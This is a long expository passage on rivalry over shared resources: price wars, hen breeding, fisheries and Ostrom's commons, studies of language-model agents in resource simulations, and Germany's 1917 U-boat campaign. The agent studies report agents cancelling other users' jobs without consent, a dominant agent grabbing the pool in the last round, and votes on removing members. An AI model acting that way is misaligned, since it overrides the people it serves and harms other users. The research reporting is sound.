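Firms can fall into the same trap. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product, and the price is 12 − Q, where Q is their total output. If one firm makes q, the owner of the other earns the most by making (12 − q)/2. Both firms are doing this when each makes 4, so that is the equilibrium. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

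If one owner wants to earn more than the other, she can raise her output to 6. The price drops to 2, and she earns 12 while her rival earns 8. She now wins by 4 instead of drawing, which is the largest lead possible against a rival who produces 4, but her profit has fallen by a quarter and his by half. If he then copies the more successful firm and produces 6 as well, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

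They may also get stuck there. If one firm cuts its output from 6 back to 4, its profit rises from 0 to 8, but its rival's rises to 12, so anyone who copies the more profitable firm will go back to 6. A firm that cares only about its relative payoff does best by making 6 when its rival makes 6.

Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved a general version of this. When identical firms copy whichever firm earned the most, and occasionally experiment, the market in the long run reaches the Walrasian outcome, where each firm produces as if it couldn't affect the price. All the firms sell at the same price, so whenever that price is above cost, the firm that sells the most earns the most and gets copied. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to other games, including some in which players draw on a shared stock.

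Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) showed in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that the theorem fails if the firms' costs differ even slightly. A firm with a small cost advantage can reduce its output a little and still be the most profitable, so its rivals may copy the reduction. Yet when Apesteguia and colleagues ran such markets in the laboratory, the Walrasian outcome still predicted the results well. Friedman, Huck and colleagues found that people tended to imitate at first but moved away from it with experience, so the ruinous phase may be temporary.

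It is ruinous only for the firms. Buyers also have a surplus, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they pay. With this demand, that surplus is Q²/2.

| Output of each firm | Price | Profits | Buyers' surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 | 18 | 54 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 6 and 4 | 2 | 12 and 8 | 50 | 70 |
| 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 72 | 72 |

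When the firms' profits fall from 32 to zero, buyers gain 40, so total surplus rises from 64 to 72. So only the two firms lose, not everyone. The gains to buyers and in total surplus are part of the usual argument for competition.

The top row shows what the firms would choose if they acted together. Choosing between outputs of 3 and 4 puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. If both make 3, each earns 18. If both make 4, each earns 16. If one makes 4 while the other makes 3, the first earns 20 and the second earns 15. Cooperating in this game means acting as a cartel, so a tit-for-tat firm that punishes its rival for selling too much earns good profits for both firms at their customers' expense, whether a manager or an AI agent sets its output. The players' total points could serve as a measure of wider welfare in Axelrod's tournament because the game affected nobody else, but the firms' total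 profits can't do so here because they leave out the customers.

Buyers could also lose their gains later. If the weaker firm quits, the survivor can make 6, charge 6 and earn 36, and the buyers' surplus falls back to 18. An owner who expected this might sensibly give up 4 in profit for a while to earn 20 more afterwards. Beating the rival would then be a means to a larger profit, and whether it was worthwhile would depend on how long the rival held out and whether another firm entered the market.

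### Breeding from the best cage

Copying the most successful individual causes trouble when that individual has succeeded at its neighbours' expense. Animal breeders face this problem with laying hens, which peck one another, sometimes fatally, when they share a cage. A hen may lay more eggs than her cage-mates partly because she injures them or keeps them from the food. If a breeder breeds from the best individual layers, the next generation may be more aggressive, and each cage may produce fewer eggs in total.

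*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an experiment that began in 1982 with White Leghorn hens. Muir housed hens with the same father together in a cage and selected or rejected them as a family rather than individually, so a hen that did well by harming her sisters no longer improved her line's chances of being selected.

| Selected line, in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
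|---|---|---|
| Hens dying in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Egg production per hen housed rose to 2.6 times its earlier level. Most of the increase came from hens surviving longer, since average survival doubled while the daily rate of laying rose by less than a third. The price war had at least helped the firms' customers, but the harm that hens did to one another helped no one outside the cage and left the farmer with fewer eggs.

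Muir kept an unselected line for comparison, but in single-bird cages, where hens can't attack one another. In the sixth generation, 9.1% of those hens died in a year, about the same as in the selected line's shared cages. Muir concluded that farmers might no longer need to trim the beaks of hens bred this way. The experiment had no line bred from the best individual layers, so it doesn't show how much worse that method would have done. Muir also didn't keep unselected hens in shared cages alongside the selected ones, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from breeding and how much from other changes over those generations.

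## What happens when rivals draw on the same resource?

A sole owner who leaves fish in the water to grow gets the full benefit later. When several people can fish the same water, anyone who holds back gives up that catch but gets only part of the later benefit. Economists call such a fishery a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is gone for the rest. Pastures and groundwater are other common examples, and a computing budget shared by several AI agents works the same way.

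### Too many boats

*The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) argued that most of what people called overexploitation in fishing reflected the fact that the sea's resources yield no economic rent, which is what remains of the catch's value after paying for boats, fuel and crew.

In a hypothetical fishery, a boat costs 10 a day to run, and each boat's daily catch is worth 30 minus the number of boats. With ten boats, each catch is worth 20 and each boat makes a profit of 10, so the fishery earns 100 a day. An eleventh boat would make a profit of 9, so someone will send it out. But it also reduces the value of each of the other ten boats' catches by 1, which costs their owners a total of 10. Boats keep joining until there is no profit left, which happens at twenty boats, when each catch is worth 10. The twenty boats together land fish worth 200 a day, the same as ten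 boats did.

The same rivalry discourages fishermen from saving fish for later. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom quotes Gordon's explanation in *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons* (1990). Fish in the sea are worth nothing to a fisherman, Gordon wrote, because "there is no assurance that they will be there for him tomorrow". The landowner with the wild site, by contrast, could benefit from waiting because nobody else could build on it in the meantime.

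The biologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in 1968 with "The Tragedy of the Commons", an article in *Science*. He imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal gets the whole benefit, while the damage from overgrazing comes later and falls on everybody, so each herder adds more animals until the pasture is ruined. As Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out, the argument was not new. Gordon and another economist, Anthony Scott, usually get the credit for the modern theory, and Hardin mentions neither. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's version conceptually flawed because it blames free will in a world with limits, and criticises it for leading to coercive remedies. Gordon had emphasised common property, which matters because a sole owner's pasture also has limits, but she doesn't have to compete with rivals for the grass.

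### Users who plan ahead

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two users who each plan ahead and allow for what the other will do, whereas the fishermen in Gordon's account might look short-sighted. *Fish Wars* extends the model to any number of users.

Let the stock be 1 when nobody fishes. If the users leave an amount y in the water, next season's stock is y^α, where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, leaving 0.25 produces a stock of 0.5. Each user values the logarithm of her catch, so a 10% larger catch adds the same value whether her catch was large or small. She discounts each future season by a factor β, here 0.9.

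Suppose the other users each take a fixed share of whatever stock they find. If 1% more fish stay in the water, next season's stock is 0.5% larger, and so is her own catch. That gain is worth αβ, or 0.45, as much to her as a 1% larger catch today. The gain the season after is worth 0.45², and so on. Over all future seasons, the gains add up to 0.45/0.55, or 9/11, of the value of a 1% larger catch today. She does best when one more fish is worth as much to her caught as left in the water, which happens when 9 fish remain for every 11 she catches.

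A sole owner therefore catches 11 fish out of every 20 and leaves 9. Two users each catch 11 for every 9 that remain, so they leave 9 out of 31. Five users leave 9 out of 64. With n users, the share left in the water is

αβ / (n − (n − 1)αβ)

and when everyone follows this rule, the result is an equilibrium.

| Users | Long-run stock | Total catch per season | Catch per user | Catch per user under the sole owner's plan |
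|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Together, five users take 86% of the fish each season, while the sole owner takes 55%, yet the five land about half as much. A fish that one user leaves in the water also adds to the other four users' catches, but each user ignores this externality. If the five counted one another's gains as their own, they would together take 55%, as the sole owner does.

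Making the users more patient barely helps. Even if β rose to 1, so that next season mattered as much as this one, five users would leave only a sixth of the stock. A sole owner would leave as little as the five do at the original β only if her discount factor were about 0.28. Someone who saw only the remaining stock might therefore mistake five far-sighted rivals for one very impatient owner.

Customers don't gain much either, unlike in the price war between the two firms. If five users take over a stock that a sole owner has kept at 0.45, they catch 0.39 in the first season, compared with her 0.25. Their catch drops to 0.22 in the second season and keeps falling towards 0.12.

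Switching to the sole owner's plan would reduce the five users' total catch for only one season. If they switch when the stock is at 0.14, their catch drops from 0.12 to 0.08, then rises to 0.14 the next season and 0.19 the season after. They don't switch in this equilibrium because each user in Levhari and Mirman's model responds to the present stock and not to anyone's past behaviour, so nobody can reward restraint or punish greed.

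Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, let the users also respond to the past and worked out when an efficient catch can be an equilibrium. The five could agree to follow the sole owner's plan, and to return permanently to the old rule as soon as anyone takes more than her share. With α at 0.5, each of them does better by keeping the agreement as long as β is above about 0.6. Patience helps here only because the users can threaten one another with a return to the old rule.

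In the model, a tiny stock recovers very fast. If the users leave 0.01, next season's stock is 0.1, ten times as large, so nobody ever fishes the species to extinction. A real stock that falls below its minimum viable population does not recover this way, so the same rivalry could permanently destroy the fishery for everyone.

### Herders who can change the rules

Ostrom's chapter models Hardin's pasture as a game between two herders. If each grazes half the animals the pasture can feed, each makes a profit of 10. If both graze as many as they like, both make 0. If only one limits their herd, that herder loses 1 and the other makes 11. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so two herders who cannot make a binding agreement will both overgraze.

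Many writers concluded that a government had to step in. Suppose an official fines overgrazers 2 and never makes a mistake. A herder with a restrained neighbour now gets 9 instead of 11 by overgrazing and 10 by holding back, so both herders hold back. If the official judges each herder correctly only 70% of the time, the same herder gets an average of 9.6 by overgrazing and 9.4 by holding back. Both overgraze again, and after fines each averages −1.4, which is worse than having no official. The official has to be right more than 75% of the time for the fine to work.

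Other writers wanted to split the meadow into two private halves. That works if grass grows evenly, but if rain falls on one side one year and the other side the next, each herder will have years with too little grass. Fish are even harder to divide because they move around.

Ostrom's main objection was that both groups treated the herders like the prisoners in the dilemma, who cannot change the rules the district attorney sets. Herders who use the same meadow every year can talk, agree on limits and pay somebody to enforce them. They also know the meadow and one another much better than a distant official does. In her version of the game, they make such an agreement whenever each herder's share of the enforcement cost is less than the 10 each stands to gain.

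The fishers of Alanya, on the Turkish coast, did something similar. About 100 of them had been fighting over the best places to set their nets. They listed the usable places, spaced so that one net would not block the next, and every September they now draw lots for them. Each boat moves one place east every day until January, then one place west every day until May, so everybody gets a turn at the good places. A fisher who arrives for his turn at a good place will notice anybody already there, so enforcement takes very little effort. The scheme does not limit the catch.

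Users who govern themselves also do better in larger comparisons. In case studies of irrigation systems, Ostrom's colleague Shui Yan Tang found that 18 of 25 farmer-run systems performed well, compared with about 40% of the 12 run by government agencies. In Nepal, Wai Fung Lam found that farmer-run systems grew more rice, shared water more evenly and stayed in better repair, after allowing for differences in terrain. A later database of 229 Nepalese systems showed a similar pattern. But farmers may find it easier to organise where the work is easier, so the comparison doesn't prove that handing them a badly run system would improve it.

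Ostrom couldn't find any one rule that successful groups had in common, but she found eight broader features, which she called design principles:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
- The people who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
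- Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government accepts their right to make rules.
- Where the resource is part of a larger system, groups at several levels share the work.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed over 100 studies of these principles in 2009, and about two thirds supported them. The low starting penalties are much milder than the threat that sustains the fish-war agreement. Ostrom and her colleagues never found a group that punished a single offence by abandoning cooperation for good.

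Self-government tends to fail when users are strangers who cannot talk to one another. In laboratory experiments that Ostrom ran with Roy Gardner and James Walker, eight people could each put tokens into a shared resource. They would have earned the most by putting in 36 tokens in total, but game theory predicted 64. Without communication, they put in even more. Talking face to face raised their earnings considerably, even though nobody could enforce a promise. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own system of fines reached 90% of the best possible result after paying the fines. When people could fine each other but not talk, they spent so much on fines that their net earnings fell.

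An outside rule can be less effective than conversation at limiting what people take. Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues ran a similar experiment in ten Colombian villages that depend on a local forest. In five villages, participants could talk to each other. Participants in the other five were given a rule setting the best amount of time to spend in the forest, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection, and they took more than those who could talk.

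### Language-model agents at the lake

In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language-model agents fish a shared lake or use a similar resource over many rounds. Most groups exhausted the resource. Newer experiments have changed both the game and the models, so their results don't form a simple trend.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives four agents a shared pool of $120. Whatever they leave doubles by the next round, up to a maximum of $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. When the agents had equal power, five of the six models in the main results kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run. The agents had little to gain by taking more, though. Taking another $3 earned an agent 1 point but lowered all four agents' scores by 0.75 each, for a net gain of only 0.25 in that round.

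Borah then made one agent a king that moved last and could take everything. Averaged over the six models, the survival rate fell by 77%. With GPT-5, it fell from 100% to zero, and the group's total payoff fell from 925 to 185. Even if the king had taken all 185, it would have earned less than the 231 an average agent earned without a king, so the typical king was not exploiting its subjects skilfully. In the surviving runs with GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share, as a patient, selfish ruler would.

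In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents write their own rules. Five agents fish a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 units a round, and an agent that falls short and has no savings left drops out permanently. The remaining fish double between rounds, up to the lake's capacity. After fishing, any agent can propose a law written as a short computer program, for instance to cap catches, move savings around or remove a member. Software tests the law, then the agents vote on it, and it stays in force if it wins a majority.

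Rehm ran each version 40 times, using eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. A run counts as a success if it lasts all 12 rounds and nobody drops out through poverty.

| Final capacity of the lake | Catch it can sustain | What five agents need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

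In the richest lake, lawmaking raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points, or nine more successful runs out of 40. The p-value for that difference is 0.035, but it rises to 0.21 after correcting for the study's six comparisons, so chance remains a plausible explanation. In the poorest lake, lawmaking made almost no difference.

The poorest lake can feed exactly four agents. The agents understood that they could remove a member, and bills that would visibly remove a named agent made up 17% of all proposals across the three lakes. Only 1.6% of those bills passed, compared with 35% of bills to cap catches. Rehm then put one removal law to repeated votes in slightly different forms. It passed 8% of the time when the removal was immediate and the preview named the agent, and 55% when the removal would come in a later round and the preview showed no victim. A gap remained even when voters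 could read the program itself.

When Rehm let one agent enact laws without a vote, every removal bill passed, but the success rate in the poorest lake was still only 15%. Longer reasoning before proposals and votes raised it to 27.5%, and all 11 of those successes involved removing somebody. A treasury of 100 units also raised it to 27.5%, but all five agents survived in ten of those 11 runs. The two results are equal by Rehm's measure, which doesn't count a removed agent as a loss, but they differ greatly in overall welfare. The treasury could also have saved far more runs. The lake falls 7 units a round short of what five agents need, or 84 units over 12 rounds, so 100 units would have covered the shortfall if the agents had fished within the limit and shared the money.

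*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that cannot make rules or talk to each other. Four copies of one model each manage the electricity of a household-like user with a surplus by day and a need at night. Each is instructed to keep its own service running. It can store energy privately, give some to a shared reserve, draw on the reserve or cut its own demand. The reserve refills fastest at a middle level and more slowly when it is nearly empty, much like a fish stock.

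Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied how fast the reserve refilled. When the agents' combined demand was no higher than the fastest refill rate, groups running on GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve. When demand was 1.2 times that rate, the groups needed to cut back, but their requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times that rate. By rounds 5 to 7, the average reserve had dropped below the level at which it refills fastest. The agents then relied more on fallback energy, and the reserve lost some of its capacity.

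The agents may have depleted the reserve because, as in the fish war, each ignored the harm its withdrawals did to the others. To test this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what four purely self-interested users would do under the same conditions if they planned perfectly. With a discount factor of 0.95, these users would have sustained the reserve, as would a planner acting for the whole group. The self-interested users would have run it down only at lower discount factors. Rivalry alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion, since the agents were also harming their own later service. They behaved as if they were impatient, but miscalculating how the reserve refills could have produced the same behavior. The same ambiguity arose with Stillwell and Tunney's button-pressers.

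### Separate agents or one coordinator

If four agents cannot manage a reserve between them, one agent acting for everyone might do better. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios where users' requests compete for the same resource. In each, it compared a single coordinator serving all the users with a team of agents, one for each user. The models tested, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were stronger than those in the lake experiments.

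In one setting, four to 16 researchers share an overnight budget that is too small to run all their AI jobs. The score is the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the best possible value. In another, four users want their code changes tested and merged before a software release, but the test machines cannot test all the changes in time.

| Setting and model | Coordinator | Team that can send messages |
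|---|---|---|
| Job budget, Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Job budget, Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software release, Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Software release, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |

Teams that could not communicate did even worse with the job budget, at 7% and 2%. But the coordinators were also far from perfect with that budget, so competition between users explains only part of the shortfall.

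These teams struggled more with inactivity and poor use of the budget than with greed. As they grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Teams also spent the budget on jobs that never finished, and they paid little attention to which jobs mattered most. In the software setting, they merged the more valuable change first in between 19% and 49% of pairs, compared with at least 97% for the coordinators.

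GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without those users' consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times a run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it. An agent that sacrifices one user's job for a more valuable one will therefore do better on a score that adds up everybody's completed work, whether or not the first user agreed.

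Paliskara and colleagues found different ways to close the gap in different settings. With the job budget, they added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. These teams outscored the coordinator in groups of four and eight users. With the software release, they gave the agents the release manager's priorities and had the lead announce which change would be left out, and the teams reached 97%. Claude Opus 5 agents did about as well when given only the priorities.

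In a third setting, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, and the agents must move a routine appointment to fit each one in. Claude Opus 5 teams handled 81% of cases successfully without messages and 69.5% with them, so communication was less useful than Ostrom's experiments might suggest, possibly because the agents could already share information through patient notes. The teams' usual mistake was to offer an urgent patient a later day. When the instructions said more clearly to book the patient that day and to act on information from other callers, the messaging teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

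### Waste without greed

A shared resource can also be underused because too many users avoid it. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads every day. Each road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers using it, so an even split would give everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes.

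The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers were likely to see the same message and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. The average rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road, apparently because they expected a rush to the other one, and they were still doing so after 100 days. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a driver on the crowded road could cut their travel time from 95 minutes to 26 by switching if no one else switched.

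A selfish driver who worked this out would switch at once, and the other drivers on the crowded road would benefit too. So the crowding is not an equilibrium, unlike the outcome of the fish war. The agents kept to one road even though they saw every day how slow their own trips were. Agents running on Claude Haiku and Gemini moved in the same direction after the warning but did not get stuck on one road. The GPT model did not get stuck either when reasoning was switched on.

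People handled the same message much better. Twelve groups of 20 people, some with the warning and some with plain travel times, stayed close to an even split between the roads. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. The group's average was lower than in an all-agent group, but people who had sent an agent to drive for them would have had longer trips, on average, than those who drove themselves.

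Giving agents different information can help. In one series of tests, travel time was lowest when only 12 of the 50 agents got the warning and the rest got yesterday's travel times. The two messages pushed agents towards different roads, so the crowd split up.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found a similar problem when agents see evidence that capacity has increased. Sixteen agents each have one job to run on either of two servers before a deadline. Server A has been down and can now process six jobs a round, although a delayed status report still lists it as unavailable. Server B can process two. In one test, nine jobs were left for the final round, and the agents saw a record of a job that had just succeeded on A. All nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose A in each of 24 trials. Six jobs finished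 and B went unused, although eight could have finished if the agents had used both servers.

Again, greed would have produced a better result. If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a 6 in 9 chance of succeeding there but is certain to succeed on B. Seven agents on A and two on B would be an equilibrium, and eight jobs would get done. A group can even do better when its agents follow good evidence less reliably. With the shorter version of the status report, only 74% of GPT-6 Luna's agents chose A after seeing the record, and its groups missed 10% of their deadlines, compared with 19% for Claude Haiku 5.5's groups.

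Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number without saying how to use it. In some groups all the agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, different numbers spread the agents across the two servers and more jobs finished, even though the agents chose each server about as often overall as before. Drawing lots for places similarly spreads out the fishers of Alanya. The loss from crowding also depends on how much time remains. In a test where neither server had failed, all 16 GPT-6 Luna agents went to server A, the ten that A turned away all moved to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. They took four rounds to do work that could be done in two, but they finished every job before the deadline.

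## Why do armies win battles and lose wars?

An army has many levels of command, each with its own measure of success. A captain has to take a hill, a general has to win a campaign, and a government has a reason for going to war. If these goals diverge, the captain can take every hill he is assigned while the government gets further from its own goal. Poor communication between the levels can't be the whole explanation, though, since Pyrrhus was both king and general and still won a battle in which he lost more men than he could replace.

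### Tactics, strategy and grand strategy

In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz distinguished tactics, the use of troops in a battle, from strategy, which he defined as "the use of an engagement for the purpose of the war" (quoted in Betts, *The Trouble with Strategy*, 2001). Later writers added grand strategy, which covers everything a state can use to get what it wants, including money, trade and alliances, and continues after the fighting stops. In principle each level serves the one above it, as an essay on the website Classics of Strategy explains.

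Tactics, strategy and grand strategy differ mainly in the length of time they cover. Suppose an army takes a village's grain without paying. Its soldiers eat well and win the next day's battle, so the decision was good tactics. A month later the villagers hide their food and guide the enemy through the hills, so it was also bad strategy. If the whole province is still in revolt ten years after the peace treaty, it was even worse grand strategy. These three judgements do not yet include the harm to the villagers, who went hungry regardless of how the war turned out.

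### What a war should leave behind

Clausewitz called war a continuation of policy by other means, so a government should judge a war by whether it achieves its political aim, not by the number of battles won. Once the effort exceeds the value of the aim, the government should give up the aim and make peace. He also warned that the result of a war is never final, because the defeated state often sees its defeat as a passing evil that can be put right later.

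Clausewitz's idea of a culminating point explains how an attacker can lose by advancing too far. Suppose an invader starts with 100,000 men against 60,000. Every 100 kilometres, he loses 10,000 to sickness, straggling and garrison duty, while the defender falls back on his depots and gains 5,000. After 200 kilometres the invader still has 80,000 men against 70,000 and could dig in and negotiate. After 300 kilometres he has 70,000 against 75,000, even if he has won every battle. Clausewitz thought an attacker must either make peace before this point or stop while he can still hold his gains. He thought politics could also weaken the attacker's position, because an invader's success can frighten other states into helping the defender.

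In *Strategy*, the British officer Basil Liddell Hart argued that the object of war is a "better state of peace", even if it is better only from one's own point of view. A government should therefore keep the peace it wants in mind throughout the war. If it fights until it is exhausted, it may be too weak to benefit from winning, and a government that thinks only of victory will probably make a bad peace that leads to another war.

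The French general André Beaufre thought strategy was essentially a struggle for freedom of action, in which each side tries to keep its own and take away the other's. In 1956 he commanded the French ground troops at Suez, where British and French forces captured Port Said within two days but then had to stop, largely because the United States was putting pressure on the British pound. In his *Introduction to Strategy* (1963), he argued that a state's freedom to act in a local conflict often depends on how outsiders respond, so the state may need to win diplomatically before its troops can achieve anything.

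In his briefing slides, the American fighter pilot John Boyd argued that people want to survive on their own terms, so they try to improve their capacity for independent action. He thought a nation should use grand strategy to strengthen its own resolve, weaken and isolate its opponent, attract those who have not taken sides, and end the conflict on terms that do not lead to another.

Everett Dolman, an American political scientist, went further in *Pure Strategy* (2005), arguing that the goal of strategy is continuing advantage rather than victory, because states keep dealing with each other after any war. His examples include Stalin, who could see by the end of 1943 that Germany would lose and turned his attention from winning the war to dominating what came after it.

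All five look beyond the next battle, but they want to protect different options. Beaufre wants to preserve one side's freedom of action and reduce the other's, so he counts an option the enemy loses as a gain. Boyd also wants to isolate the opponent, but he pays more attention to third parties, whose willingness to help is one of a state's own options. Clausewitz wants the state to keep enough strength to achieve its political aim, and once it has a secure peace on those terms, the war has served its purpose. Dolman would say that a state had a poor strategy if it got everything it asked for but can't influence what happens next.

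For Liddell Hart and Boyd, the main reason to care how the enemy fares after a war is that a bad peace leads to another war. The end of Carthage shows how this differs from caring about the enemy's welfare for its own sake. In 146 BC the Romans destroyed the city and sold the survivors into slavery, and Carthage never fought them again. If the welfare of the defeated matters only because they might fight back, it is hard to find much wrong with that peace. Boyd might object that such cruelty drives neutral states towards Rome's enemies, but that objection still concerns Rome's interests. In just-war theory, by contrast, a state owes something to enemy civilians even when it will never have to fear them. None of the five includes that duty among the aims of strategy.

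### Germany's submarine campaign of 1917

By the end of 1916, Germany was holding its ground on land, but its enemies had more people and resources, and a British blockade was keeping out food. German submarines, or U-boats, could attack Britain's imports in return. But under the laws of war, a warship had to stop an unarmed merchant ship and get its crew to safety before sinking it, and a submarine that surfaced to do this was an easy target. U-boats had killed American citizens by attacking without warning, and after American protests, Germany had promised in May 1916 to follow the rules.

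On 22 December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, asked the army's leaders to support an unrestricted campaign, in which U-boats would sink any ship near the British Isles, including neutral ones, without warning. Holtzendorff (1916) calculated that 10.75 million gross tons of shipping (a measure of the space inside ships) were serving Britain. Sinking 600,000 tons a month for five months would remove 3 million. He also expected fear to keep away two fifths of the roughly 3 million tons of neutral shipping, or another 1.2 million, bringing the total loss to 4.2 million tons, or 39%. He declared that Britain could not bear this and would have to ask for peace within five months, before the summer harvest. U-boats following the old rules were sinking about 400,000 tons a month, which would remove only about 18% over the same period.

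Neutral sailors' fear accounts for more than a quarter of the reduction Holtzendorff forecast, so he counted harm to outsiders as a benefit. He knew the campaign would probably mean war with the United States, but he thought this would make little difference in the time available, because American troops could not cross in large numbers without ships and American money could not replace the ships.

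The Kaiser approved the campaign on 9 January 1917, and it began on 1 February. Submarines had sunk 328,391 tons of shipping in January under the old rules.

| Month in 1917 | Tons sunk by submarines | Total since 1 February | Holtzendorff's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 520,412 | 520,412 | 600,000 |
| March | 564,497 | 1,084,909 | 1,200,000 |
| April | 860,334 | 1,945,243 | 1,800,000 |
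| May | 616,316 | 2,561,559 | 2,400,000 |
| June | 696,725 | 3,258,284 | 3,000,000 |

The monthly figures come from the website Weapons and Warfare, and the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online gives the same figure for April. Other counts differ slightly. Divernet's *List of Shipwrecks in 1917 World War 1* gives 540,006 tons for February and 881,027 for April. Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* (2000) gives an average of 629,862 tons for the first four months, compared with 640,390 in the table. By any of these counts, the U-boats were sinking about as much as Holtzendorff had promised, and by the end of June they were 9% ahead of his target, but Britain did not ask for peace.

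Holtzendorff had counted ships, but Britain needed the food and materials they carried, and it found ways to manage with fewer ships. Herwig points out that four ships a day could carry all the grain Britain needed, so the government gave grain priority over other cargoes. Holtzendorff's experts believed the country had only 12.5 weeks' worth of wheat, but the British saved about another 13 weeks' worth by mixing other flours into bread. Farmers ploughed up grassland, which reduced meat stocks by as much as 24% but raised net food output by 2.3 million tons. Altogether, changes in what Britain produced and consumed eventually freed 6.7 million tons of shipping, about twice what the U-boats sank in those five months. By 1918 British civilians were probably getting more calories than in 1914.

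Convoys then reduced the losses themselves. Thirty ships sailing separately may give a U-boat on their route thirty chances to attack, but thirty sailing together are not much easier to spot than a single ship, so the U-boat will probably miss them all. If it does find them, it can fire only a few torpedoes before the escorts attack it. Holtzendorff had dismissed convoys because he expected them to offer U-boats many easy targets. The British navy had opposed them too, but Britain adopted the system in late April. According to Herwig, only 393 of the 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoy were lost.

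The effect shows up in British shipping losses, which fell from 545,282 tons in April 1917 to 364,858 in July and 253,087 in December. A contributor to *British merchant shipping losses 1917*, an online discussion begun by Turner (2007), quoted these figures from Archibald Hurd's official history. However, regular ocean convoys began only in June, and the five months in Holtzendorff's forecast ended on 1 July. His forecast would have failed even if the British had introduced convoys a little later, because Britain was already coping with the losses he had thought it couldn't bear.

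The United States broke off relations on 3 February and declared war on 6 April. The submarines were one reason. Another was that the German foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, had secretly offered Mexico an alliance against the United States in January, and the offer became public in March. Holtzendorff was right that American troops would be slow to arrive. Herwig puts the number in France at only 225,000 by the end of 1917. But by the summer of 1918 half a million were at the front and another 10,000 were landing every day.

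Some American soldiers travelled to France in German ships. Many German liners had taken refuge in American ports when the war began in 1914. Holtzendorff had arranged for their crews to damage them so badly that nobody could sail them in the first few months of war with the United States, which was long enough because his plan ended in July. The Americans repaired the ships, and 18 of them carried almost half of the 962,000 soldiers whom the US Navy escorted to France.

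The campaign also narrowed Germany's choices on land. The prospect of a large American army was one reason Germany attacked in France in the spring of 1918, according to *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats*, a collection of documents about the decision (Gay, 2026). The attack pushed the Allies back but used up Germany's best troops. At the end of September the generals told the Kaiser that the war was lost.

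### The warnings before the decision

In 1920 a committee of the new German parliament published a report on the campaign, which Gay reprints, listing six mistakes. The planners had misjudged Britain's economy and the help it could get from America, overestimated how much neutral shipping would stay away, and given too little weight to countermeasures. They had also underestimated America's military strength and believed that U-boats could stop its troopships. Finally, they had considered whether Germany's own supplies would last only in the immediate future, and not what would happen if there was no peace by the summer of 1917 and American entry prolonged the war.

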